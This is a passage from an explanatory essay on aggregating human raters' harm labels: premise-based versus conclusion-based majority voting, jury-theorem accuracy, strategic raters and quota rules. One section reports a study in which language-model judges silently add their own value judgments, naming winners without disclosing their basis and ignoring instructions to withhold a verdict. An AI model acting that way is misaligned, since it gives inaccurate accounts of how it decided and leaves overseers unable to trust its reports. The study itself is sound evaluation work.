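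The hate-speech guideline is one of the exceptions. Majority voting on its three criteria never overrules a unanimous verdict, because two answers are always enough to determine the verdict. If the label is "not hate speech", a majority answered "no" on the threat criterion and a majority answered "no" on one of the other two. Any two majorities in an odd panel share a rater, and that rater's own verdict must have been "not hate speech". Under an OR rule with three criteria, majority voting can overrule a unanimous verdict, because "safe" requires three "no" answers and three majorities need not have a rater in common.

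### Whether a unanimous verdict should stand

The natural objection is that a panel should not reach a verdict that all its members reject. Nehring thinks how strong this objection is depends on whose interests are at stake, and gives the example of an investment that returns ten times the amount invested if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9%, just below the 10% needed to break even. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% for both, so the chance of success rises to 25% and the investment looks excellent.

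Nehring argues that if the two are investing their own money, they should decline. Both expect to lose, and it would be paternalistic to tell them that the average of their beliefs is wiser than what either of them believes. If they are instead trustees managing a fund for a child, they have no personal stake, so what they want carries no weight in itself, and their opinions matter only as evidence about what is best for the child.

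Raters who apply a company's written policy (prescriptive annotation) are like the trustees. Raters who report their own reactions to a reply (descriptive annotation) are more like the investors, especially if the developer recruited them to represent the people who will read such replies. The objection is therefore stronger for descriptive annotation.

Unanimity might still be good evidence, even from people with no stake. Nehring argues that it adds nothing if the verdict depends only on the criteria and the criteria are *epistemically independent*, meaning that evidence on one has no bearing on another. The judgments on the criteria then contain everything the panel knows. If one rater in three found bias, one in three found misinformation and one in three found dangerous advice, it shouldn't matter whether the same rater found all three or a different rater found each.

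This condition often fails in labelling work. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, describe crowdworkers who label a photo as Paris if they can see the Eiffel Tower or the Triumphal Arch. If Notre-Dame is added to the list and each of three workers ticks a different landmark, the premise-based label is "not Paris", because each landmark gets only one vote. But the workers may have recognised the rooftops and street signs first, then looked for a box to tick. Their agreement that the photo shows Paris would then be evidence, and the three landmark questions would not capture it. Raters can likewise recognise a reply as nasty before they look for a criterion it meets.

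Pettit's argument about reasons also looks weaker when the raters agree. Nehring observes that a group acting in its own interest hardly needs to justify a decision that no member contests. But the person most likely to contest a harm label is the person who wrote the text, who is not on the panel.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

A more ambitious defence is that some unanimous verdicts carry no weight. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls unanimity *spurious* when people agree on a conclusion but not on their reasons for it.

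In Mongin's example, an international organisation offers to pay for a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people expect the bridge to bring so many goods and visitors that the old way of life will disappear, and they welcome this. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but each group would oppose it if it shared the other's expectations. Mongin concludes that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build.

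An observer who has only these people's reasons to go on finds that the reasons conflict. Mongin adds that this does not commit the observer to the opposite conclusion. If a unanimous "harmful" verdict is spurious, the developer therefore has one less argument for the label "harmful" but no new argument for "safe", the label the premise-based procedure produces. Sending the item to an expert would fit Mongin's argument better than storing either label.

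The three raters of the driving advice also disagree less deeply than the people in the bridge example. Under an OR rule, one rater's reason never counts against another's verdict. If Rater 1 came to share Rater 2's view of the joke, Rater 1 would find two faults in the reply instead of one and would still call it harmful. The raters' agreement is spurious by Mongin's definition because they reject one another's findings, but it is much harder to dismiss.

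Raters can also have incompatible reasons within a single criterion, where the premise-based procedure can't detect them. Suppose a reply gives a death toll for a war. Two of five raters tick "misinformation" because they think the figure is too high, and two others tick it because they think it is too low. The criterion passes with four votes, although neither view has a majority. Mongin acknowledges that whether agreement counts as spurious depends on how finely one distinguishes people's reasons. On a rating form, the list of criteria determines how finely reasons are distinguished.

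Even people who agree on their reasons can mislead an observer if each knows something the others don't. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each whether the number of white balls drawn was more likely even (zero or two) or odd (one). Someone who drew white will answer "odd", since the other person probably drew black. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew white, so the number is even. Raters are rarely in this position because they all read the same text, though one may recognise a slang term that the others miss.

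A developer can have someone read the items that every rater called harmful but on which no criterion won a majority. If the raters seem to have shared a concern but ticked different criteria for it, the form probably divides the criteria badly.

### How the division of criteria changes the label

Suppose a form has separate boxes for "insult" and "slur" under an OR rule. Two of five raters tick "insult", two others tick "slur", and the fifth ticks nothing.

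| | Insult? | Slur? | Insult or slur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Raters 3 and 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Rater 5 | no | no | no |
| Votes for "yes" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Premise-based label | no | no | yes |

The derived label is "safe" when the form has two boxes and "harmful" when it has one, although both forms express the same policy. The conclusion-based label is "harmful" either way, because four raters object to something.

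Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, treat this as a general problem. A decision can be put to a group in different but logically equivalent ways, and the result may depend on which one the organiser picks. They argue that a good procedure should give the same result under every equivalent framing, but meeting that standard can mean treating raters unequally.

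Under an OR rule, merging criteria pools their votes, as grouping the DICES questions does, so it can change a label from "safe" to "harmful" but never the reverse. If the developer merges all the criteria into one, the premise-based label becomes identical to the conclusion-based label. If the form has dozens of narrow criteria, a majority of raters will rarely mark any one of them. The form's designer therefore makes the labels more or less strict by choosing the number of criteria, perhaps without meaning to.

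Merging criteria has the opposite effect under an AND rule. If the developer replaces "targets a protected group" and "is demeaning" with a single question about both, a rater has to see both features to answer "yes". The merged criterion can then fail to get a majority even though each separate criterion had one.

A developer can test how much this matters without collecting new ratings by merging the most similar criteria in each rater's stored answers, recomputing the labels and counting how many change. Asking new raters the merged question is a separate experiment, because people may answer a broad question differently from the narrow ones. Balagopalan and colleagues found a similar difference between judgments of features and judgments of violations.

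After the test, the developer still has to decide which division is right. One reasonable approach is to merge two criteria if the company would respond to both in the same way and raters often confuse them. This might apply to "insult" and "slur", but not to "insult" and "instructions for self-harm", because a company would want to know which of those the panel had found. The developer should choose the grouping before looking at the labels, because afterward it would be easy to pick the one that gives the most convenient results.

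Asking people which procedure seems fairer may not help much. In two experiments by Bonnefon, framing the judgments positively or negatively could reverse participants' preferences between procedures. A harm policy can be framed either way, since "harmful if any criterion is met" and "safe only if no criterion is met" are the same rule.

### Raters who care only about the outcome

According to Dietrich and List, whether raters can gain by misreporting their judgments depends on what they want. *Reason-oriented* raters want the panel's labels on the criteria to match their own, while *outcome-oriented* raters care only about the verdict.

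Suppose three volunteers moderate a forum under an OR rule, and give their honest answers about a post.

| | Unfair bias? | Misinformation? | Rater's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | no | harmful |
| Rater 2 | no | yes | harmful |
| Rater 3 | no | no | safe |
| Premise-based label | no | no | safe |

Rater 1 wants the forum to remove the post. If Rater 1 also ticks "misinformation" without believing it, that criterion gets two votes out of three and the label becomes "harmful". Under the conclusion-based procedure, Rater 1 would have no reason to lie, because two of the three honest verdicts are already "harmful".

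Rater 1 doesn't need to know how the others will vote. Under an OR rule, an extra tick can change the label from "safe" to "harmful" but never the reverse, so an outcome-oriented rater can tick every box for a post they think is harmful, and none for a post they think is safe, without risking pushing the label the wrong way. If every rater does this, each criterion gets as many ticks as there are raters who think the post is harmful, and the premise-based label matches the conclusion-based one. Dietrich and List prove more generally that when raters are outcome-oriented, the two procedures give the same verdicts in equilibrium, a state in which no rater can gain by changing only their own answers.

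The developer then has the verdicts of the conclusion-based procedure, stored with false reasons. In the example, a misinformation classifier would learn from a post that only one of three people thought contained misinformation.

Reason-oriented raters have no such incentive, because the procedure decides each criterion independently and an extra vote for an answer never makes it lose.

The people most likely to care about the outcome are volunteers with strong views, activists who organise to report posts, and employees who know that a certain verdict will block a product launch. Auditors can look for raters who tick either every box or none. This pattern does not prove that a rater is answering strategically, since someone who strongly dislikes a post may sincerely see every fault in it, but in both cases the answers on the separate criteria are less informative than they seem.

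### Replacing a rater's criteria with other people's

The premise-based procedure applies the decision rule to a set of findings that may not match any individual rater's. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how agreement changes when other people's findings replace a rater's own. They used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of chatbot responses. Each person rates which response is more helpful, more truthful and more harmless, on a five-step scale from −1 to 1, and gives an overall preference.

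The researchers derived a winner from the three scores with a strict rule. A response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response is better on something, or the two are equal on everything, there is no winner. They first applied the rule to a rater's own scores, and then to the average scores of the other three raters. Both times, they checked the result against the same rater's overall preference.

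In 2,707 cases, the rater had a clear overall preference and the rule produced a winner from both the rater's own scores and the peers' average scores. The winner contradicted the rater's preference in 16 cases (0.6%) when the rule used the rater's own scores and in 780 cases (28.8%) when it used the peers' average scores. The peers' scores did not match the preferences of any of the 80 raters in the analysis better than the rater's own scores did.

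Averaging might have caused the gap by combining different opinions into one that nobody held. To check, the researchers replaced the rater's scores with those of one randomly chosen peer. This comparison covered the 2,175 cases in which all three sets of scores produced a winner.

| Source of the criterion scores | Contradictions | Share of 2,175 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own | 12 | 0.55% |
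| One peer | 651 | 29.93% |
| Average of three peers | 590 | 27.13% |

A single peer did no better than the average, so averaging was not the cause. People disagreed about the criteria. The rule described very well how they got from their own scores to an overall preference.

The figure of 29.93% probably reflects how often two people with clear preferences preferred different responses, since the rule almost always reproduces a person's own preference. A majority of overall preferences would have contradicted many of the same raters. The results do not show that 29% of premise-based harm labels are wrong, because any single label will contradict some raters when they disagree about the verdict. Harm labelling also differs from what the audit tested. MultiPref contains graded comparisons between two responses, not yes/no answers about one, and Pan and colleagues left the rater out of the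 group whose scores they averaged, whereas a rater on a labelling panel has a vote. The audit does show that even with a sound decision rule, a label may not represent a particular person's judgment.

### When the rule does not decide

Pan and colleagues also point out that a rubric can fail to determine a winner, however accurately people score its criteria, if it doesn't explain how to trade them off. In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Response A names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. Response B recommends one way and keeps within a limit of 12 words. Each response meets the two criteria that the other fails. If the criteria A meets have a weight of 0.35 each and those B meets 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. The rubric is compatible with both sets of weights.

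A judge who names a winner anyway has added their own value judgment. Pan and colleagues call this *silent value completion* when the judge does not disclose it, and they found it in language models used as judges. When given no trade-off rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of 400 trials with conflicting criteria, and in 119 of those it gave no premise that would justify the choice. When instructed to withhold a winner in such cases, it always did.

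Six smaller models without a reasoning step did much worse. They received the exact result for each criterion and were told not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted, yet they picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 instances, a model chose the same response even after the researchers swapped the order of the two. It always chose the response that won on more criteria, although the instructions had ruled out majority voting. A team that uses models to score criteria would do better to derive the verdict with a few lines of code.

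A pure OR or AND rule leaves no such gap, because it gives a verdict for every combination of yes/no answers. The gap appears when a policy requires reviewers to weigh several factors, for example the severity of a possible harm against the educational value of the text. The premise-based procedure can't be used until someone turns that requirement into a rule.

Adding a trade-off rule decides more cases, but the added decisions may be less reliable. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, another set of human comparisons, with four criteria. The strict rule produced a winner in 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and contradicted 0.9% of the clear overall preferences among them. They then allowed each criterion a weight between 20% and 40%, which in effect lets three criteria outvote one. This decided another 756 comparisons, but the winner contradicted 3.9% of the clear preferences among those.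 Pan and colleagues therefore recommend recording which verdicts follow from the original rubric and which depend on an added trade-off rule, so developers can check the two groups separately.

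## Taking the majority of overall verdicts, and which procedure is more often right

Counting the raters' overall verdicts guarantees a label that most of them agree with. But with this conclusion-based procedure, there may be no reason for the label that most raters accept. If the criteria have correct answers, we can also calculate which procedure is right more often. Under an OR rule, the premise-based procedure does better on harmless items and the conclusion-based procedure does better on harmful ones.

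### The case for counting verdicts

The majority can be taken over verdicts that raters give directly or, as in DICES, over verdicts computed from each rater's criteria. At most one rater in a panel of three, or two in a panel of five, can disagree with the resulting label. Unlike the premise-based procedure, this one never overrules a unanimous verdict, which matters most under descriptive annotation.

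Direct verdicts can also reflect harms that the form doesn't list, or several faults that are each too minor to tick but serious in combination.

The same freedom carries a risk. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz give the example of a university department voting on tenure for a colleague, which requires both good teaching and good research. If the members vote only on tenure, nobody can see whether they considered teaching at all, or whether they added private concerns. Similarly, when a rater gives only an overall harm verdict, nobody can see the reasons behind it.

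### Labels without a reason that a majority accepts

Suppose a platform's three reviewers judge a user's post, and their answers follow the pattern of the driving-advice example, in which each rater ticked a different criterion. The conclusion-based label is "harmful", so the platform removes the post. If the user asks what was wrong with it, the platform can't name a fault that its reviewers agreed on, because on each criterion two of the three answered no.

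Taking the majority of overall verdicts also makes appeals harder. If the author proves that the accident statistic is genuine, Rater 3 would call the post safe, but Raters 1 and 2 would still form a majority for "harmful". The author must also refute the complaint about the joke or the one about amber lights, although the panel has already rejected both by two votes to one. If the platform kept only the label, the author doesn't know which complaints to answer. As Bovens and Rabinowicz point out, people can contest a public decision much more easily when the group has voted on the reasons for it.

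Storing the majority label for each criterion alongside the majority verdict makes the training data worse, because the labels can contradict each other. This post would be stored as "no" on all three criteria and "harmful" overall. A model with a separate output for each question can learn this pattern, and it will then label similar posts harmful while marking every criterion "no". Any code that applies the OR rule to the model's criterion outputs will label the same posts safe.

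A model that has to obey the OR rule can't fit these labels at all. Suppose it gives criterion $k$ a probability $x_k$ of being met and treats the criteria as independent, so that the probability of "safe" is $z=\prod_k(1-x_k)$. Training usually minimises the log loss, which adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the stored labels. The "no" labels together contribute $-\ln z$ and the label "harmful" contributes $-\ln(1-z)$, so the loss on this item is

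$$-\ln z-\ln(1-z),$$

which is smallest at $z=\tfrac12$. The best the model can do is call the post harmful with a probability of 50%, however many criteria there are. This assumes that every label has equal weight in the loss. No published experiment appears to have measured what such labels do to a real model, which also learns from thousands of consistent items.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Some criteria have correct answers, such as whether a statistic in a reply is genuine. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in the same 1785 work as his paradox, is about votes on a single such question. It assumes an odd number of voters, at least three, who answer independently, each with the same probability $p$ of being right. If $p$ is above one half but below 1, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the number of voters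 grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 92.2% of the time.

By the same theorem, if each voter is right less than half the time, the majority is right less often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 0% as the panel grows.

This is a problem for verdicts under an OR rule. Suppose a reply is harmless and the form has two criteria, each of which a rater judges correctly with an independent probability of 0.7. Any mistake makes the rater's verdict "harmful", so the verdict is right only 49% of the time, slightly below chance, even though the rater is well above chance on each criterion.

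Bovens and Rabinowicz used the theorem to compare the two procedures. They assumed that every rater has the same $p$ on every criterion, whether or not the item meets it. They also assumed errors are independent, both between raters and between one rater's answers to different criteria. They used an AND rule, because tenure requires both merits, but their results also apply to an OR rule if "yes" and "no" are swapped.

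### Three raters and two criteria

With an OR rule, three raters and $p=0.7$, the two procedures give the correct verdict this often:

| Criteria the reply meets | Correct verdict | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | safe | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One | harmful | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Both | harmful | 95.3% | 97.7% |

The majority is right on any one criterion with probability 0.784. If the reply meets neither criterion, the premise-based procedure is right only when the majority is right on both, which has probability $0.784^2$, or 61.5%. The conclusion-based procedure is right when at least two of the three raters reach the verdict "safe". Each rater does so with probability 0.49, so the procedure is right with probability $3(0.49^2)(0.51)+0.49^3$, or 48.5%.

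If the reply meets one criterion, the premise-based label is wrong only when the majority misses that criterion and correctly rejects the other, which has probability $0.216\times0.784$, or 16.9%. A single rater's verdict is wrong with probability $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, and a majority of three such verdicts is wrong 11.4% of the time. If the reply meets both criteria, the premise-based label is wrong only when the majority misses both (4.7%), and a single rater's verdict is wrong with probability 0.09.

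On replies that meet neither criterion, adding raters drives the two procedures apart.

| Raters | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 11 | 85.0% | 47.3% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 42.0% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 26.3% |
| 10,001 | almost 100% | 2.3% |

The conclusion-based figure falls slowly because 49% is close to one half. If raters were right on each criterion only 60% of the time, the figure for a panel of 101 would be about 0.2%. If their accuracy on each criterion were above the earlier threshold of about 71%, both columns would approach 100%. On harmful replies, the accuracy of both procedures approaches 100% for any $p$ above one half.

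### Why each procedure wins where it does

Whenever the two labels differ under an OR rule, the premise-based label is "safe" and the conclusion-based label is "harmful". The premise-based label is therefore right if the item is really harmless, and otherwise the conclusion-based label is right. List derives this from the vote counts alone, so it doesn't depend on the raters' error rates or on independence, as long as each rater's verdict follows the rule.

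Bovens and Rabinowicz attribute the advantage on harmful items to the fact that raters can reach the right verdict by mistake. When a reply is biased but contains no misinformation, a rater has a 49% chance of judging both criteria correctly, a 21% chance of finding the bias but also wrongly ticking misinformation, and a 9% chance of missing the bias and ticking only misinformation. In all three cases, the rater's verdict is "harmful". False ticks rarely reach a majority, so the premise-based procedure filters out many of them and loses some correct verdicts as a result.

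Which procedure is more accurate overall therefore depends on how common harmful replies are. If every harmful reply met exactly one criterion, the conclusion-based procedure would be more accurate for the three raters only when more than 70% of replies were harmful. Some errors are also more serious than others. If 100 out of 1,000 replies are harmful, the premise-based procedure flags about 117 fewer harmless replies than the conclusion-based one but misses about 6 more harmful ones. The conclusion-based procedure is then justified only if missing a harmful reply is about 20 times as bad as flagging a harmless one. Missing instructions for building a weapon might be that bad, but missing a rude joke is unlikely to be.

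Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, examined a panel of 11 with $p=0.7$ when one kind of error is worse than the other. They also used an AND rule. In the OR version of their example, each criterion has a 30% chance of being met, and missing a harmful item is up to twice as bad as a false flag. The premise-based procedure still gave the best expected result.

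A long form makes the contrast much larger. If the 5% flags in the earlier example of five raters and 16 criteria are all mistakes, the premise-based label is right about 98% of the time and the conclusion-based label only 39%. If the reply meets one criterion, and each rater has a 5% chance of missing it, both labels are right more than 99% of the time. More careful raters reduce the difference. With two criteria, three raters and $p=0.9$, the premise-based label is right for a harmless reply 94.5% of the time and the conclusion-based label 90.5%.

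Under an AND rule, the figures in the first table apply in reverse order. The premise-based procedure correctly labels an item that meets both criteria 61.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the conclusion-based procedure. The conclusion-based procedure is better on items that meet one criterion or neither. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that, with an AND rule, the conclusion-based procedure tends to be more accurate when the panel is small, the raters are not very competent and few items meet the criteria. The last condition is normal in content moderation, where most posts are harmless. So if harm is rare, the more lenient procedure will usually be right more often. This is the premise-based procedure for an OR rule and the conclusion-based procedure for an AND rule.

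All these figures are for computed verdicts. Direct verdicts may be more or less accurate, because a rater who judges a reply as a whole doesn't accumulate errors from separate judgments on each criterion. If raters who give direct verdicts recognise a harmless reply 60% of the time instead of 49%, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the premise-based procedure. In the experiments by Balagopalan and colleagues, direct verdicts were more lenient than computed ones, which would improve accuracy on harmless items but reduce it on harmful ones. A developer can measure the accuracy of direct verdicts only on items whose correct label is known.

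### Being right for the right reasons

A panel is right for the right reasons if it reaches the correct verdict and judges every criterion correctly. With three raters, two criteria and $p=0.7$, the premise-based procedure achieves this 61.5% of the time, whichever criteria the reply meets. When a reply meets exactly one criterion, the verdict is correct 83.1% of the time, but that total includes the 16.9% of cases in which the majority finds that the reply meets both criteria and the 4.7% in which it finds that the reply meets only the wrong one.

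The conclusion-based procedure produces no labels for the criteria, so Bovens and Rabinowicz test it differently. They count it as right for the right reasons if more than half of the raters each judge every criterion correctly, which happens 48.5% of the time here. By this measure, the premise-based procedure never does worse, because if most raters are right about both criteria, then most are right about each. The reverse does not always hold, since the majorities on the two criteria may consist of different people.

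Hartmann and Sprenger (2012), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, think this comparison is unfair. This form of the conclusion-based procedure gives no result when no complete set of answers has the support of more than half the raters, and Bovens and Rabinowicz count that as an error. Hartmann and Sprenger instead compare the premise-based procedure with one that always gives a result. The alternative picks the set of criterion answers that the most raters gave, and breaks ties in favour of the rater listed first. For the three raters in the example, that set is entirely correct 56.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the original conclusion-based procedure and 61.5% for the premise-based procedure.

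They also prove that the premise-based procedure is more likely to get every criterion right than any other *unbiased* procedure, meaning one that treats "yes" and "no" alike on each criterion. This holds for any odd number of raters and however often each criterion is met, provided the raters judge independently and are equally competent, with $p$ above one half. A biased procedure that favours "no" could do better if the developer knows that most items are harmless. Hartmann and Sprenger add that choosing the most common set of answers is often only slightly less reliable.

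Whether the reasons matter depends on what happens after the decision. In an example from Hartmann and Sprenger, a city council rejects a new harbour because it expects no profit. The harbour would have been profitable, but it would also have damaged a marine reserve. The decision was right, and Hartmann and Sprenger think the mistaken reason does little harm. But an unsuitable job applicant who is given a false reason can contest the rejection, and a journal editor may stop using a referee who rejects a bad paper by attacking its one sound argument.

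A developer that uses labels only to filter training data is much like the council, because it still removes the right text when a label is correct but the reasons for it are wrong. A platform that explains removals to users is closer to the employer. Reasons also matter to a developer that trains a classifier for each criterion, because every false reason becomes a wrong training label.

### When errors are correlated

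The two procedures become more alike when a rater who is wrong about one criterion tends to be wrong about the other too. For example, a rater who misses the irony in a post might take it as both insulting and false. If being right about one criterion always means being right about the other, each rater with $p=0.7$ reaches the right verdict on a harmless reply 70% of the time instead of 49%, and both procedures are right 78.4% of the time with three raters. As List notes, the jury theorem then applies directly to the verdict.

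Errors that several raters share are more serious because adding raters does not remove them. Suppose raters are right on each criterion 90% of the time for plainly written replies but only 30% of the time for sarcastic ones. If two thirds of the replies are plain, the average is again 70%. A very large panel will get almost every plain reply right and almost every sarcastic one wrong, so its accuracy on harmless replies is about 67% under both procedures. If raters were right 70% of the time on every reply, it would be almost 100% under one procedure and almost 0% under the other. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict which procedure will do better.

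Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine language models acting as judges. In the main test, the models classified how the two sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were related, for example whether the second followed from the first. The majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The models' majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, compared with a predicted 94% or so if their errors had been independent. The best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs.

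Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, that gives 2.2. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be worth only about 2.6. Human raters may have more varied errors than models trained on similar data, so these figures don't transfer to a human panel, but the formula does if the developer has some items with known answers. For harm labels, it should be applied to each criterion separately, since raters may share a blind spot for medical misinformation and not for insults.

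### When no fact settles the matter

Comparing the procedures' accuracy requires a correct answer for each criterion. If two raters disagree about whether a joke is offensive because they have different values, neither has made an error, and $p$ has no meaning.

Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some contexts the right decision is whichever one a legitimate procedure produces. They think this is often the wrong description, though, because people who lose a vote may accept the procedure and still believe that the group made a mistake by its own standards. An outvoted rater could think the same about a joke that the majority passed. But even if there is a correct answer about the joke, there is no agreed way to identify it, so the developer can't check whether raters are right more than half the time. If they are right less than half the time, a larger panel makes the label more likely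 to be wrong.

Under prescriptive annotation, a label can be counted as correct if it matches what the team that wrote the policy would decide. The developer can then estimate $p$ by having that team judge a sample of items. This measures how well raters apply the policy, regardless of whether the policy is a good one.

Under descriptive annotation, the developer can still measure how well a small panel represents a larger population, but the result depends on which fact about the population the panel is meant to estimate. In a population like the earlier pool, a different 20% tick each of three criteria and 60% call the reply harmful. With random panels of five, the conclusion-based label matches the population's majority verdict, "harmful", about 68% of the time, and the premise-based label matches it 17% of the time. If the target is instead the label implied by the population's majorities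 on the criteria, which is "safe", the premise-based label matches 83% of the time and the conclusion-based label 32%. Each procedure is better at estimating its own target, so the developer has to choose a target before comparing their accuracy.

### Which procedure people prefer

Bonnefon's *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* reports the first experiment on which procedure people prefer. Its 1,092 participants read a story about seven administrators who decide whether an employee will move to a new job. The employee must be both young and trilingual, which is an AND rule. Four administrators think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think both.

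Each participant read one of four versions. The job was either highly sought after or one that nobody wanted, and the second requirement was either speaking three languages or having long management experience, which young people seldom have. Participants then indicated on a five-point scale whether they preferred a vote on each criterion or a single vote on the whole profile.

| Job | Second requirement | Preferred voting on each criterion |
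|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | trilingual | 35% |
| Unwanted | management experience | 42% |
| Coveted | trilingual | 50% |
| Coveted | management experience | 52% |

Participants were more willing to vote on the criteria when this gave the employee a coveted job than an unwanted one. They also favoured it slightly more when the two criteria rarely go together, perhaps because they didn't expect to find anyone who clearly met both. Simplicity had by far the largest effect. Most participants found a single vote simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

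Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch. In one experiment, 260 people saw seven experts' judgments of an employee and decided whether the employee was "competent and motivated". After two unrelated tasks, they saw the same table of answers with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated". A second experiment with 244 other people used "or" instead of "and".

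| Question about the employee | Chose the premise-based answer | Chose the conclusion-based answer |
|---|---|---|
| Competent and motivated? | 61% | 39% |
| Incompetent and unmotivated? | 45% | 55% |
| Competent or motivated? | 43% | 57% |
| Incompetent or unmotivated? | 56% | 44% |

In every row, the majority chose the procedure that favoured the employee. Bonnefon suggests that people choose the procedure most likely to prevent the error that worries them. That error is wrongly excluding someone from a positive description or wrongly including someone in a negative one. It is not clear whether they do this deliberately. All participants saw the positive version first, so the order may have influenced their choices.

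The last row is the closest to a harm form with an OR rule, and a small majority there chose the lenient, premise-based answer. But a lenient mistake about the employee in this story has no obvious victim, whereas a lenient harm label can expose readers to a dangerous reply. People thinking of those readers might well choose the other procedure. The results are therefore better evidence of which errors people fear than of which procedure is fair.

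Some evidence suggests that people are happier with decisions reached through reasons. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, cites a study in which juries that settled the facts before discussing a verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied. In another, mock jurors who worked this way were more satisfied even when they disagreed with the result. Unlike jurors, though, raters usually don't talk to one another. Bonnefon also reports that many people in pilot tests could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly, so a platform that uses it should not expect users to understand it from a one-line explanation.

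### When to use each procedure

The premise-based procedure is better for an OR rule when the criteria are mostly factual, most items are harmless and the form is long. It is also better when somebody has to explain the label or hear an appeal, or when the developer trains a separate model for each criterion.

The conclusion-based procedure suits a developer that has recruited raters to represent the people who will read the replies and wants to know whether most of them object. It also suits an AND rule when few items are harmful, and an OR rule when missing a harmful item would be far worse than flagging a harmless one. A developer that chooses it should keep every rater's judgments on the criteria, so that each verdict can be traced to its reasons, and should not train one model on majority labels for both the criteria and the verdict.

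If finding the correct labels is possible but expensive, the developer can compare the procedures without estimating any error rates. The procedures differ in accuracy only on items where their labels conflict, so experts need only judge a random sample of those. Under an OR rule, if the experts find 30 out of 100 such items harmful, the premise-based procedure was right on the other 70. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the developer can choose the premise-based procedure if both kinds of error are equally bad.

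## Other rules that keep criteria and verdict consistent

The premise-based procedure can overrule a unanimous verdict, and the conclusion-based procedure can leave a verdict without a reason. A developer who dislikes both can choose among several other rules, but List and Pettit's theorem also applies to these, so each must give up one of the theorem's conditions. The table shows the label each rule gives the driving-advice reply, which three raters each objected to on a different ground.

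| Rule | Facilitates harm? | Unfair bias? | Misinformation? | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag is enough | yes | yes | yes | harmful |
| More than 75% must agree | no label | no label | no label | harmful |
| Fixed order, verdict last | no | no | no | safe |
| Fixed order, verdict first | no | no | yes | harmful |
| Fewest differences from the raters' forms | tie | tie | tie | harmful |

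### A fixed number of flags for each question

A team could require one flag for "facilitates harm", three for "unfair bias" and another number for the verdict. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, call this a *quota rule*. It gives up systematicity, because the thresholds can differ between questions and between "yes" and "no". It still treats all raters alike and decides each question from the votes on that question.

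Let criterion $k$ get the label "yes" once $t_k$ raters flag it, and let the verdict be "harmful" once $t$ raters judge the item harmful. Under an OR rule with two or more criteria, only one set of these thresholds always produces a complete and consistent form.

If $t$ is larger than some $t_k$, then $t_k$ raters can flag criterion $k$ while nobody flags anything else. The criterion then gets "yes" but the verdict is "safe". Consistency therefore requires $t \le t_k$ for every criterion $k$.

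The other danger is that $t$ raters call the item harmful but spread their flags too thinly for any criterion to get a "yes". Nehring's condition for protecting unanimous verdicts rules this out once $t$ replaces the size of the panel:

$$\sum_k (t_k-1) < t.$$

By the first condition, each term of the sum is at least $t-1$, so $m(t-1)<t$, where $m$ is the number of criteria. If $m$ is two or more, $t$ must be 1. The sum must then be below 1, so every $t_k$ is also 1. One rater's flag must therefore be enough for every question, which is the one-flag policy described earlier.

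Dietrich and List prove a general version for any form. For each minimally inconsistent set of $z$ answers, the numbers of votes needed to accept each answer must add up to more than $n(z-1)$, where $n$ is the number of raters. The number of these inequalities depends on the form, not the size of the panel, so standard optimisation software can search for suitable thresholds without checking any profiles.

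The search may find none, as with the earlier hate-speech guideline that mixes OR and AND. The inequalities for its OR part require a threshold of one flag for both "targets a protected group" and "is demeaning". If one rater ticks only the first criterion and another ticks only the second, the post gets both labels and must count as hate speech, although no rater reached that verdict.

Even where the one-flag rule works, it is a problem on a long form because a single mistaken flag is enough to label an item harmful. If five raters each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly ticking each of 16 boxes, the panel will label about 55% of harmless items harmful, and adding raters raises that share. Each mistaken tick also becomes a "yes" for that criterion in the training data. The rule is more useful as a first screen, when an expert reviews every item it flags.

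### Supermajorities that may return no label

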